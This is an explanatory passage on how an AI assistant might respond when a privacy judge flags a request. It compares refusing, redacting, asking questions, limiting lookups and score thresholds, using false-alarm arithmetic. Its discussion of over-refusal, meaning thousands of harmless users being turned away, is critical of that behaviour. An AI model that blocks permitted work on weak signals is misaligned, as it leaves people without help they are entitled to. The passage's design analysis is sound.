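Refusing is the hardest response to justify. In the worked example, 9,900 people would get no advice about a boss, a partner or a relative so that the assistant could turn away 900 others, some of whom would try again with different wording. People who have been refused may also learn to leave out context, and so get worse advice. Refusal makes sense when the request is clearly harmful, such as when someone asks for the new address of an ex-partner who moved to avoid them, but a flag from a judge with so many false alarms isn't enough reason on its own.

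Ponomarenko and colleagues' results suggest that users would notice redaction, even though it looks gentler. Redacting only the stored copy is much better, because the user still gets a full answer and a false alarm affects whoever analyses the logs later. However, it doesn't stop the assistant from misusing the details in the meantime.

Asking works best when the answer would change what the assistant writes. Before drafting a group email about a manager's absence, for example, it is useful to ask whether the team knows why she's away. If the user wants to know how to support her, asking whether they have her permission to discuss this is pointless. With 10,800 flags, even good questions will start to feel like routine interruptions.

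Of the possible responses to a flag, limiting lookups disrupts most harmless requests least, since advice about cancelled meetings doesn't require a search of anyone's calendar. Nearly all of the 9,900 users would never know that the judge had flagged them. The exceptions are users who make requests such as "Draft a note to my manager about her leave", for which the assistant should still be able to look up the manager's email address. But the limit doesn't prevent harm that needs no lookup, such as a file that uses a manager's chemotherapy against her.

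Many judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, so an operator can limit lookups at a low score and refuse only at a high one. Suppose that at the high score the judge catches half the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. The assistant would then refuse 599 requests, of which 500 would be real cases, so about five in six refusals would be correct. Another 400 real cases would get an answer with limited lookups, and 100 would get through with no safeguard.
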